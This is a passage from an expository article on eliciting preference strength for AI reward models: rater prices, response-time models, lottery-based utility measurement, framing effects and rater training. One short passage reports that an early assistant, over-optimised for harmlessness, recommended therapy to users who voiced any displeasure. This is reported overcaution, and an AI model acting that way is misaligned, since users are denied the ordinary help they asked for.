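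Labelers in this study named prices but paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly. If labelers exaggerate every price by the same factor, the rescaling removes the exaggeration, but exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others does harm. A labeler might name a high price for correcting a stranger's dose because that seems responsible, or a low one because they will never take the medicine. Under some payment rules, respondents do best by naming their true price, but these rules require real money and a real exchange, which is hard to arrange for answers to somebody else's question.

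Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments are another reason for caution, because participants priced risky bets far above the values implied by their own choices. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers pick the better response before they give a price, so the price can't contradict the choice, but the amount may still depend on what comes to mind when people think about money.

The direction of the question may also matter. The labelers always priced the gain from moving from the worse answer to the better one. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, a user who already gets the better answer would want more than that price to give it up. Training improves some answers and worsens others, so an assistant that looks better on the labelers' prices could still leave existing users feeling worse off.

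### How long a rater takes to choose

Labelling software can record response times for free, and raters don't have to think about money. The idea is that people choose quickly when one option is much better and hesitate when the options are close. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a rater accumulates evidence until there is enough of it to decide. The evidence starts at zero and wanders up and down at random, but on average it drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap. When it reaches +a the rater chooses A, and when it reaches −a the rater chooses B. The barrier a stands for caution, since a rater with a higher barrier waits for more evidence. The model gives

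P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap multiplied by 2a. With a = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
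| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choices change so little that a developer would need hundreds of repetitions to notice, but the decision time halves. Response times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, which choices alone measure badly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple consequence of the model. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. At the moment of decision, the evidence stands at +a or −a, so its average is a times the average choice. The evidence also grows by the utility gap every second, so its average must equal the gap times the average decision time. Therefore

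gap / a = (average choice) / (average decision time)

Suppose a rater compares the same two options ten times and always picks A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices alone gives an infinite gap between the two options. The new estimate, which also uses decision times, is 0.5 if the decisions took two seconds on average and 1 if they took one second. Li and colleagues then fit a regression across many pairs, so each pair also helps estimate preferences for options with similar features.

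Differences in caution distort the estimate when a developer pools several raters. In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, the barrier ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5. Two people at the ends of this range could have identical preferences, yet the response-time formula would make the less cautious one's preferences look 3.5 times as strong. Choice frequencies, which measure 2a times the gap, would make them look 3.5 times as weak. (Multiplying the two estimates cancels a, but an estimator built on this idea performed less consistently in Li and colleagues' tests.)

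Those tests used simulations based on real people's choices. In one dataset, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. In another, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they had an equal chance of getting either food in the pair they picked. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate new answers. A learning algorithm tried to find each simulated person's favourite option within a fixed amount of time, and it made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the tests can't show how well the method works when real people depart from that model.

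The decisions were also very quick. In the food dataset, the average barrier was about 1.4, so even a decision between equally good options takes about two seconds on average, whereas raters need minutes to compare two long answers.

### Learning from one timed label per pair

Li and colleagues' formula needs averages over repeated answers to the same question, while preference datasets usually have one label for each pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the method to single labels. They train a model t to predict the average decision time for each pair, and use the choices to get a rough first estimate r₀ of the reward gap. Let Y be the choice (+1 or −1), T the recorded time and r the reward gap they want to learn. The obvious approach is to minimise

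(Y − r × t)²

but any error in the predicted time then goes straight into the reward. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

The extra term nearly cancels the error. The pair in the table with a gap of 2 has an average decision time of 0.482 and an average choice of 0.964. If the time model predicts 0.40 for this pair, the obvious approach estimates the gap as 0.964 / 0.40 = 2.41, which is 20% too high. The correction uses the average difference between the recorded times and the prediction, which is 0.082. If the rough estimate r₀ is 1.8, the new estimate is (0.964 − 0.082 × 1.8) / 0.40 = 2.04, which is 2% too high. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀, so it is small when both are small. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

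Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in an answer's features, errors grow exponentially with the size of the rewards if a model learns from choices alone, and much more slowly with their method. Their most realistic test uses Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. The test used a reward model called PickScore in place of human raters, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times.

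The method helps more with measuring preference strength than with identifying the better response. In another simulation, with 2,000 pairs and very cautious raters (a = 2.5), it halved the squared error of the rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. The value lost by picking the worse option of a new pair fell by only 18%.

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions about timing. It uses only the order of the response times, and compares them only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater. Say a rater took 20, 35 and 90 seconds over three comparisons, and call the reward gaps between winner and loser s₁, s₂ and s₃. Training maximises

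exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) × exp(s₃) / (exp(s₃) + 1)

The last factor is the Bradley-Terry probability for the slowest comparison. The other two factors push the model to assign larger gaps to quicker comparisons. If a rater takes a break, the effect is limited, because recording 900 seconds instead of 90 changes nothing if that comparison is the slowest in its group either way. A label without a recorded time forms its own group, for which the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

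In simulations with groups of labels that differed widely in speed, *ResponseRank* matched the standard Bradley-Terry method with 61–83% of the data. Each simulated training set had only 50 comparisons.

### Real labelling times

*ResponseRank* also reports a test with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers to 5,323 prompts, with four labels for each pair. The researchers grouped the labels by rater and text length, then trained reward models on the response times within each group. These models performed poorly. Models trained with the raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" did better, but on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench, they scored only 0.6 points higher than Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

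Agreement between the four raters did help. Using it in place of response times raised the score by 3.0 points and matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is therefore useful for ranking answers, but it is a poor measure of how much the difference between them matters, since raters can all prefer one answer just because the other has a typo.

The researchers suspect that the MultiPref response times failed to measure preference strength because raters also had to judge several qualities and justify their choices, which added to the recorded times. A simpler task might work better, but nobody has shown this for AI answers.

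Reading time would remain a problem even in a simple task. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 150 words take 75 seconds to read and two answers of 600 words take five minutes. Someone who reads 300 words a minute finishes the longer pair a minute sooner. These differences are far larger than the second or two in which people chose between snacks. Li and colleagues assume that a person spends the same time taking in every question. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that this time may depend on the text in language tasks, and their method tolerates small errors in it, but not errors of several minutes.

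Grouping labels by rater and length, as *ResponseRank* does, removes the average effect of both on response time. It can't remove the effect of a dense paragraph, a phone call, or a rater who stops reading at the first mistake. Careless raters are a bigger problem, because people who click without reading answer fastest, and Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies. If a careless rater answers the same question many times, their random choices average out to zero, and so does the estimated gap. With only one label for each pair, a careless click looks like a strong preference because it is fast.

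The problem remains even with attentive raters, because response times partly measure how easy a difference is to see. In an earlier example, 99% of raters noticed a typo and 70% caught a wrong dose, so the average choices are 0.98 and 0.40. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the dose gets the larger gap only if raters decide about it in less than 41% of the time they need for the typo. Checking a dose usually takes longer than spotting a typo, so the typo still gets the larger gap.

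### The same strength, different gambles

*ResponseRank* illustrates why preference strength matters with an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. It argues that the safe action might be better if the good outcome is only slightly preferred to the mediocre one, while a strong preference could justify the risk. This argument treats strength of preference as if it were risk utility.

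The earlier rater saw the step from wrong to adequate as equal to the step from adequate to excellent, but still wanted a 70% chance of an excellent answer before giving up an adequate one. Another rater might accept a 50% chance, yet name the same prices and take the same time over every comparison. A reward model trained on either prices or response times will not distinguish between these two raters.

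Whitfill and Slocum's positive theorem assumes that a rater maximises expected utility and values every dollar equally. For such a rater, two steps with equal prices must also be equal steps in risk utility, so a 50% chance must be enough, which rules out the more cautious rater. A developer has to offer a real rater the gamble to find out which of the two they resemble, and Whitfill and Slocum list choices between lotteries among the methods they would like to see tried next.

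## Using lottery questions to set the reward scale

Decision researchers have asked people to choose between lotteries since at least the 1950s, and a developer can ask raters to choose between lotteries whose outcomes are AI outputs. The simplest version gives distorted numbers if raters overweight or underweight probabilities. The tradeoff method takes more work but cancels this weighting exactly. However, it needs outcomes that vary in small steps, such as minutes or sums of money, and texts don't vary that way.

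### The standard gamble

Suppose an assistant can produce three summaries of a rental contract. The best is complete and correct. The middle one, M, is correct but doesn't mention who pays for repairs. The worst gets the rent wrong. The developer sets the reward at 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, and wants to know what reward between 0 and 1 to give M.

In a standard gamble, the rater chooses between M for sure and a lottery that gives the best summary with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The developer varies p until the rater finds the two options equally good. Under expected utility, the lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so

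u(M) = p

If the rater switches at 90%, M gets a reward of 0.90. Under rank-dependent utility, the best summary gets the weight w(p) instead, so

u(M) = w(p)

Tversky and Kahneman fitted a weighting curve for gains in which w(0.9) is about 0.71. M is worth 0.71 to a rater with that curve, so a developer who records 0.90 underestimates how much the missing clause matters to the rater. The rater values adding the clause (0.29) at 41% of the value of correcting the rent (0.71), but in the recorded rewards, the figure is 11%.

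A developer can't tell from one lottery question whether a rater is cautious or weights probabilities. The earlier rater who wanted a 70% chance of an excellent answer before giving up an adequate one was cautious, but she maximised expected utility. Another rater might agree with her that the adequate answer is halfway between wrong and excellent, but not be cautious and instead weight probabilities using the curve. He would want a 65% chance, because w(0.65) is about 0.5. Their replies are almost the same, but the adequate answer should get a reward of 0.7 for her and 0.5 for him.

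Asking raters to score M directly on a scale from 0 to 100 would avoid probabilities, but Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that there is no reason to expect the average of such scores to be the right guide to decisions. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser might stretch the scale in some places and compress it in others.

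A developer can also keep the probability fixed and vary the sure outcome to find the certainty equivalent. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked the same people both kinds of question. For example, someone who thinks $40 is worth as much as a 50% chance of $100 should answer 50% when later asked what chance of $100 is worth as much as $40. This holds even for people who weight probabilities, because the weight of a 50% chance is the same in both questions. Yet the probability question led to systematically higher utilities, so probability weighting can't be the only cause of the distortion.

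The most likely additional cause is the reference point. When the question fixes the sure outcome, people tend to treat it as something they already have, so they see the lottery as a possible gain and a possible loss. Wakker and Deneffe mention another cause, that people pay more attention to probabilities when they have to give one as their answer.

### Lottery equivalents

In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville proposed removing the sure option. They argued that older methods produce a scale that depends on the probabilities in the questions. Those methods also base each question on the previous answer, which carries any bias into later questions, and they keep changing the range of outcomes and the reference point.

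In a lottery equivalent, the rater compares two lotteries. One gives M with a 50% chance and the worst summary otherwise. The other gives the best summary with probability r and the worst otherwise, and the developer varies r until the rater is indifferent. Under expected utility, 0.5 × u(M) = r, so

u(M) = r / 0.5

Under rank-dependent utility, the weights remain:

u(M) = w(r) / w(0.5)

For the rater who values M at 0.71, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42, so the first lottery is worth 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.30. A 26.5% chance of the best summary has the same value, so she names 26.5%. A developer who assumes expected utility divides 0.265 by 0.5 and records M's value as 0.53. This lottery-equivalent estimate is too low, whereas the standard gamble's was too high.

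The size of the error depends on the chance of getting M. The answers below come from the same rater, whose true value is 0.71.

| Chance of M | Matching chance of the best summary | Reward if the developer assumes expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (standard gamble) | 90% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 46.8% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 26.5% | 0.53 |
| 35% | 17.6% | 0.50 |

These numbers come from the fitted curve, and real people may be more consistent. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, had 65 economics students in Murcia value health states with five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. The students' answers violated expected utility in the three methods with a sure outcome, and prospect theory explained those answers better. They found no violations in the two methods that compared lotteries with each other, so prospect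 theory brought no improvement there. They suggest the students may have overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do.

A lottery equivalent needs no correction if raters behave like those students, but the reward in the example is 0.18 too low if they behave like Tversky and Kahneman's. A developer can check which is the case by asking a rater about M at both a 75% and a 35% chance. If the two implied rewards differ by more than the rater's repeated answers do, she is probably weighting probabilities.

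*Equal Tails*, a study of measurement methods, proposes a modification that gives all the lotteries in a comparison the same range of outcomes. One way to do this with the summaries would be to offer M with a 50% chance, the best summary with 25% and the worst with 25%. The other lottery gives the best summary with probability q and the worst otherwise. Expected utility then gives

u(M) = (q − 0.25) / 0.5

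and rank-dependent utility gives

u(M) = (w(q) − w(0.25)) / (w(0.75) − w(0.25))

Both formulas give similar results because the weighting curve is nearly straight between 25% and 75%. The rater from the table would name about 62.5%, and the developer would record 0.75, much closer to the true 0.71. With this curve, the error is never more than about 0.04, whatever M is worth. In the study's experiments, the modified lottery equivalent and the modified certainty equivalent gave results consistent with the tradeoff method. The modification suits AI outputs because only the probability has to vary and the three summaries can stay the same, but raters have to think about a lottery with three outcomes.

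### How the tradeoff method cancels the weights

Wakker and Deneffe keep one probability p throughout and vary an outcome instead. The developer picks two reference outcomes, r and a better one R, and a starting point x₀ that is better than both. The rater then says which outcome x₁ would make these two lotteries equally good:

- x₁ with probability p, otherwise r
- x₀ with probability p, otherwise R

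The second lottery has the better outcome in the "otherwise" case, so x₁ has to be better than x₀ to compensate. The next question uses x₁ in place of x₀ to find x₂, and so on.

Under rank-dependent utility, the better outcome in each lottery has the weight w(p) and the worse one has 1 − w(p). The first answer therefore means that

w(p) u(x₁) + (1 − w(p)) u(r) = w(p) u(x₀) + (1 − w(p)) u(R)

Moving the terms with x to one side gives

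w(p) × (u(x₁) − u(x₀)) = (1 − w(p)) × (u(R) − u(r))

The second answer gives the same equation with x₂ and x₁ on the left, and the right-hand side doesn't change. The two left-hand sides must therefore be equal, and dividing by w(p) leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

The rater has marked two steps of equal utility, and the developer doesn't need to know her weighting curve. The proof is the same under expected utility, with p in place of w(p).

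The proof requires the x outcomes to be always better than the reference outcomes, or always worse. Suppose the outcomes are minutes saved, p is 50%, and the developer starts at x₀ = 6 with R = 9. In the lottery between 6 and 9 minutes, 6 is the worse outcome and gets a weight of 0.58. In the other lottery, x₁ is the better outcome and gets a weight of 0.42. Because these weights differ, they don't cancel. Under prospect theory, the x outcomes must also be all gains or all losses.

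The probability drops out, so nobody has to state it. The developer can describe an event, such as "if the client's file is complete", or say that one outcome will "probably" happen. Two raters may understand "probably" differently, as long as each gives it the same weight in every question.

### What the method found for life years and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the tradeoff method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. The usual operation would give them 5 more years of life if they had the first disease and 6 if they had the second. A new operation would give only 2 years for the first disease, and participants said how many years it would have to give for the second to be as good as the usual operation. The analysis excluded 13 participants, nine because they misunderstood the questions, left some blank or couldn't answer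 them, and four because their last answer required an unrealistically long life.

The average answers of the other 41 were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps, starting from 6 years, grew from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so later years added less utility. If utility is 0 at 6 years and 1 at 31.5 years, then 17 years has a utility of 0.5.

The researchers then measured the same scale with certainty equivalents and standard gambles. Under expected utility, all three methods should have agreed. In the table, the third column should match the second, and the last should match the first.

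| Utility from the tradeoff method | Years, tradeoff method | Years, certainty equivalents | Probability named in a standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 53.5% |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 69.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 87.5% |

The certainty equivalents made people look somewhat more cautious than the tradeoff method did, and the standard gambles made them look much more cautious. Only 20 people answered the standard gambles, but 14 of them named higher probabilities on all three questions than the tradeoff method predicted, and nobody named lower ones on all three. In a second experiment, 36 students and finance researchers answered questions about investments. The certainty equivalents didn't differ significantly from the tradeoff answers, and the standard gambles again made people look more cautious.

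These disagreements don't prove that the tradeoff method is right. In 16 of 81 cases, participants took a shortcut and added the same amount at every step, which makes utility look like a straight line whatever their real values are. The other methods have a similar weakness, since 20 of the 81 gave certainty equivalents that match the average payoffs.

*Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) provides a stronger test. It compares the utility of money measured with the tradeoff method to people's direct judgements of strength of preference, which involve no risk. The two scales didn't differ significantly. Utilities estimated from certainty equivalents for lotteries with a one-third chance of the better prize also agreed with them. The weighting curve predicts this agreement, because people give a chance of one third roughly its true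 weight.

When the better prize had a two-thirds chance, the certainty equivalents differed significantly from the other measurements under expected utility, so the experiment was large enough to detect at least some differences. The weighting curve gives a two-thirds chance a weight of about 51%, and all four measurements agreed once the researchers corrected for this weighting.

This result suggests that the tradeoff method measures something close to strength of preference, at least for money. If so, a rater's extra caution in standard gambles would come mostly from probability weighting and loss aversion, and training on tradeoff utilities would leave that caution out. This suits a developer who has decided to weight probabilities linearly, but one who wants to preserve a user's steady caution would have to measure it separately.

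### Correcting standard gambles afterwards

A developer can also ask the easier questions and correct the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose this for cases where an analyst can't meet with people to help them resolve their inconsistencies, as is usual in a labelling project.

The correction for a standard gamble assumes that the rater treats M as her reference point. The lottery then offers her a gain of 1 − u(M) with probability p and a loss of u(M) otherwise. If losses count λ times as much as gains, she is indifferent when

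w⁺(p) × (1 − u(M)) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(M)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting curves for gains and losses. Solving for the utility gives

u(M) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, including λ = 2.25, the correction is large.

| Probability the rater names | Expected utility | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
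| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In the 2001 experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents. The 2005 Murcia study also supports the corrections for questions with a sure outcome, but not for comparisons between two lotteries.

They do less well on Wakker and Deneffe's data. Applying the full correction to the average standard gambles in the two experiments gives the following utilities.

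| Utility from the tradeoff method | Life years, uncorrected | Life years, corrected | Money, uncorrected | Money, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The correction roughly halves the average distance from the tradeoff utilities for life years but doubles it for money. Correcting averages only approximates correcting each person's answer, but the contrast is too large to ignore. People seem to have been more averse to gambling with their lives than with their investments, and a formula with fixed parameters can't account for that difference.

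Fixed parameters also ignore differences between raters. If a rater treats probabilities linearly, isn't loss averse and names 90%, she values M at 0.90, but the full correction would reduce that to 0.65. A developer could instead measure each rater's weights. The tradeoff method identifies an outcome worth 0.5 to the rater, and a standard gamble about that outcome then shows which probability she treats as a half. If it is 65%, then when she answers 65% about a contract summary, she also values that summary at 0.5.

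This works only if the rater treats risk the same way in both settings, and Wakker and Deneffe's participants did not. They gave the outcome worth 0.25 an average probability of 53.5% in questions about life years and 35.8% in questions about money. A developer should therefore measure the weights using outcomes as similar as possible to the texts that raters will judge.

### An illustration with minutes saved

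The experiments above involved health, survival and money. Whitfill and Slocum worked with raters of AI answers, but they asked for hypothetical prices and offered no lotteries. The following application to AI outputs is therefore an illustration with invented numbers.

A law firm uses an assistant to draft routine letters, and the developer wants a reward scale for the time that a good draft saves. Minutes saved suit the tradeoff method because they can vary by small amounts and more is always better. Errors per letter would suit it less well because they come in whole numbers and can't go below zero.

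The rater compares two versions of the assistant. The client's file is complete for half of all letters. Version A saves 16 minutes when the file is complete and 9 when it isn't. Version B saves 4 minutes when the file is incomplete, and the developer asks how many minutes it would have to save on complete files for the rater to consider the two versions equally good. The developer then replaces version A's 16 minutes with the rater's answer and asks again.

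Suppose two raters both value time saved at its square root, so 16 minutes are worth 4 and 64 minutes are worth 8. The first gives a 50% chance a weight of 50%, and the second gives it a weight of 42%.

| | Answers with linear probabilities | Answers with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| First answer | 25 | 29 |
| Second answer | 36 | 46 |
| Third answer | 49 | 66 |
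| Fourth answer | 64 | 90 |

The second rater asks for more at every step, because she gives less weight to the good case. But each list consists of equal steps in that rater's utility, and both lists fit the same square-root curve. For the second rater, the developer can set the reward at 0 for 16 minutes, 0.25 for 29, 0.5 for 46, 0.75 for 66 and 1 for 90.

If the developer had asked her for the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 16 or 90 minutes, she would have said about 40 minutes. Assuming expected utility, the developer would then have given 40 minutes a reward of 0.5, which is the reward that belongs to 46 minutes.

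The developer can check the rater's answers with a second pair of reference outcomes. For example, the developer changes version B's 4 minutes to 5, then adjusts version A's figure for incomplete files until the rater again considers 29 and 16 minutes on complete files a fair match. With these new reference figures, 46 minutes should match 29, and 66 should match 46. If they don't, the rater either made mistakes or weighted the case of a complete file differently from one question to the next.

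### From minutes to texts

The developer now has a scale for minutes but still needs rewards for texts. Contract summaries don't improve in steps as fine as minutes, so a rater who needs a summary slightly better than M to balance two lotteries may find that none exists. Even a quantity that varies finely can reach its limit before the lotteries balance, as it did for the four people in the survival experiment. Text quality also has a limit, because nothing is better than a perfect answer.

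One way to avoid this is to match texts to minutes without a lottery. The rater chooses between summary M and a flawless letter that saves her 30 minutes, then 60, then 45, until she is indifferent. If she settles on 46 minutes, M gets a reward of 0.5. The choices involve no probabilities, so probability weighting can't distort the match. But this method has the same weaknesses as asking for a price, since a question about minutes may draw attention to the time a summary saves and away from the harm a mistake would do.

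When no quantity seems comparable to the texts, the modified lottery equivalent is the better choice because it needs only three texts and a changing probability. The worst text shouldn't be a catastrophe. If the worst outcome were an assistant that deletes all the firm's files, a rater might want a 99.9% chance of a perfect summary before risking it, and almost every summary would get a reward close to 1. The answers would also fall in the range where the weighting curve is a guess. Comparing ordinary texts with an ordinary bad text, and placing that bad text relative to the catastrophe in a separate question, is safer. Any error in that question then affects only comparisons that involve the catastrophe.

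Errors spread more widely in the tradeoff method, because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the first rater in the table had said 27 minutes instead of 25, her later answers would have been 38, 52 and 67. Wakker and Deneffe note that if every answer has an independent error of the same typical size, the typical error in the ninth value is three times that in the first. A short series with a few large steps limits this problem but gives a coarser scale. Lottery equivalents avoid it, because every question uses the same best and worst texts.

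The number of questions is another obstacle. If raters' answers range over 64 minutes, it takes six choices to narrow an indifference point to one minute, because each choice halves the range. Four steps of the tradeoff method therefore take 24 choices per rater, not counting any repetitions to measure error. Asking raters to type in each indifference point would take only four questions, but Loomes and Pogrebna found that stated values can conflict with choices.

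The layout of the choices also affects how people answer. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy reports a test in which people made a long series of choices between a safe and a risky option. When the whole series appeared as one list, 52% took the risky option in the fourteenth row if any row could determine their payment, and 70% did if only that row counted. When each choice appeared on its own screen in random order, the figures were 59% and 56%, a negligible difference.

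Showing each choice on a separate screen raised the share of people who switched back and forth between safe and risky options from 5% to 33%, though most of these inconsistencies were minor. Healy still recommends separate screens. Asking a fixed set of choices in random order takes more questions than halving the range after each answer, but it prevents paid raters from improving later offers by misreporting earlier preferences.

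Lottery questions are therefore practical for a few dozen anchor answers, but not for a whole dataset. The anchors should come from different kinds of prompts, and every question should use the same best and worst texts, so that a medical answer and a poem get rewards in the same unit. Ordinary comparisons can then place each remaining answer between anchors from the same kind of prompt. The developer should keep some lottery questions out of the fitting and check whether the final rewards predict raters' choices on them. If raters weight probabilities, even correct rewards will mispredict some of these choices, so the developer has to include the weights in the prediction before concluding that the rewards are wrong.

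## Writing instructions and training raters

The wording of a lottery question can change a rater's answer even when the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. Wording also affects ordinary comparisons, where labels depend on how the instructions define "helpful", which answer they call the current one, and what they lead raters to believe about the AI system. Developers can also use this sensitivity deliberately by training raters to answer in the way the reward model assumes. This has worked in small experiments with a simple driving game, but nobody has yet shown that it leaves raters' own values unchanged.

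### The same options in different words

In the best-known example, from 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of every 100 patients live through surgery, and others that 10 of every 100 die. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

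*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how collection methods affect training data, notes that survey respondents answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. Most preference labels are opinions, and the paper adds that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts.

A stated reference point can make a rater see the same result as a gain or a loss. Suppose a rater compares two coding agents, one that always fixes 80 of 100 bugs and one that fixes either 90 or 70 with equal probability.

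| Sentence in the instructions | Steady agent | Erratic agent | Rater picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The current agent fixes 70" | Sure gain of 10 | Even chance of gaining 20, worth 8.4 | Steady |
| "The best rival fixes 90" | Sure loss of 10 | Even chance of losing 20, as bad as losing 9.1 | Erratic |

These figures use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves and count every bug equally. An expected-utility maximiser who counts bugs equally would be indifferent in both rows. Prospect theory predicts the reversal, but direct tests with raters of AI agents are hard to find.

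The verb in the question can also affect which option raters favour. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites research on people choosing between two holiday destinations, one of which has both more good features and more bad ones. People tend to pick that destination whether they are asked which they prefer or which to cancel. Raters might likewise pick an AI answer with a brilliant explanation and a serious error when asked which answer is better, and pick it again when asked which they would remove.

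The same paper suggests that asking only which response is better may make reward models more sensitive to good features than to bad ones. Its evidence comes from reward models' scores, which separated positive words more sharply when the prompt asked for the best thing ever and negative words more sharply when it asked for the worst. But reward models learn from ordinary text before they are trained on labels, so the labelling question may not be the cause.

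The order of questions can also affect labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites an experiment in which raters marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both questions were on one screen, and in 33.8% in a version with a different question order. Earlier items can affect labels too. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. According to *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), wording, order and format can also affect the performance of models trained on the labels.

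The evidence on left and right positions is more reassuring. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), when the answers were in random order, people preferred the second one almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges preferred it more often than that. However, raters who favour the first answer could be cancelling out others who favour the second.

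### What "helpful" means

Some changes in wording alter what raters are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) instructed raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and to ignore safety and ethics entirely. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a broader definition of helpfulness that includes redirecting ill-informed requests.

Suppose a user asks how to remove the guard from a table saw to cut faster. One answer gives clear steps, and the other recommends a safer tool. The same rater should choose the first answer under the narrow definition and may well choose the second under the broad one. Each label is correct under its own definition, but the difference between them acts as noise when a reward model is trained on a mixture of both.

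The narrow definition lets a developer measure helpfulness and safety separately, but the developer must then decide how to combine them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly solved it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

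In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF mixes survey research with content moderation, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge disagreements. They examined documents OpenAI has published since 2017 and found current disclosure insufficient. Without seeing the instructions, an outsider can't tell whether a preference in the data came from the raters or from the developer.

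### Teaching raters what the reward model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first released in 2025 and expanded in 2026, tested whether raters can learn to answer as a reward model assumes. They used the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' earlier study and the same two models, partial return (only the rewards inside a recording) and regret (which also counts where the van ends up). The researchers tried three interventions:

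- They displayed each recording's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling raters to use it. A real project couldn't do this, because it would need to know the rewards already.
- They taught raters to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them feedback on 12 practice pairs, and then asked which path scored higher on it.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

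They also trained some raters on the van game and then had them label recordings from an unfamiliar spaceship game. Each rater labelled 35 to 50 pairs. The table gives the share of labels that match the model that raters were supposed to follow.

| Intervention | Target model | Raters (with / without) | Match without | Match with | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
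| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
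| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The last column shows whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often, which the researchers judged from charts rather than with a statistical test. Partial return gained most from the interventions because untrained raters hardly followed it, whereas they already followed regret fairly well.

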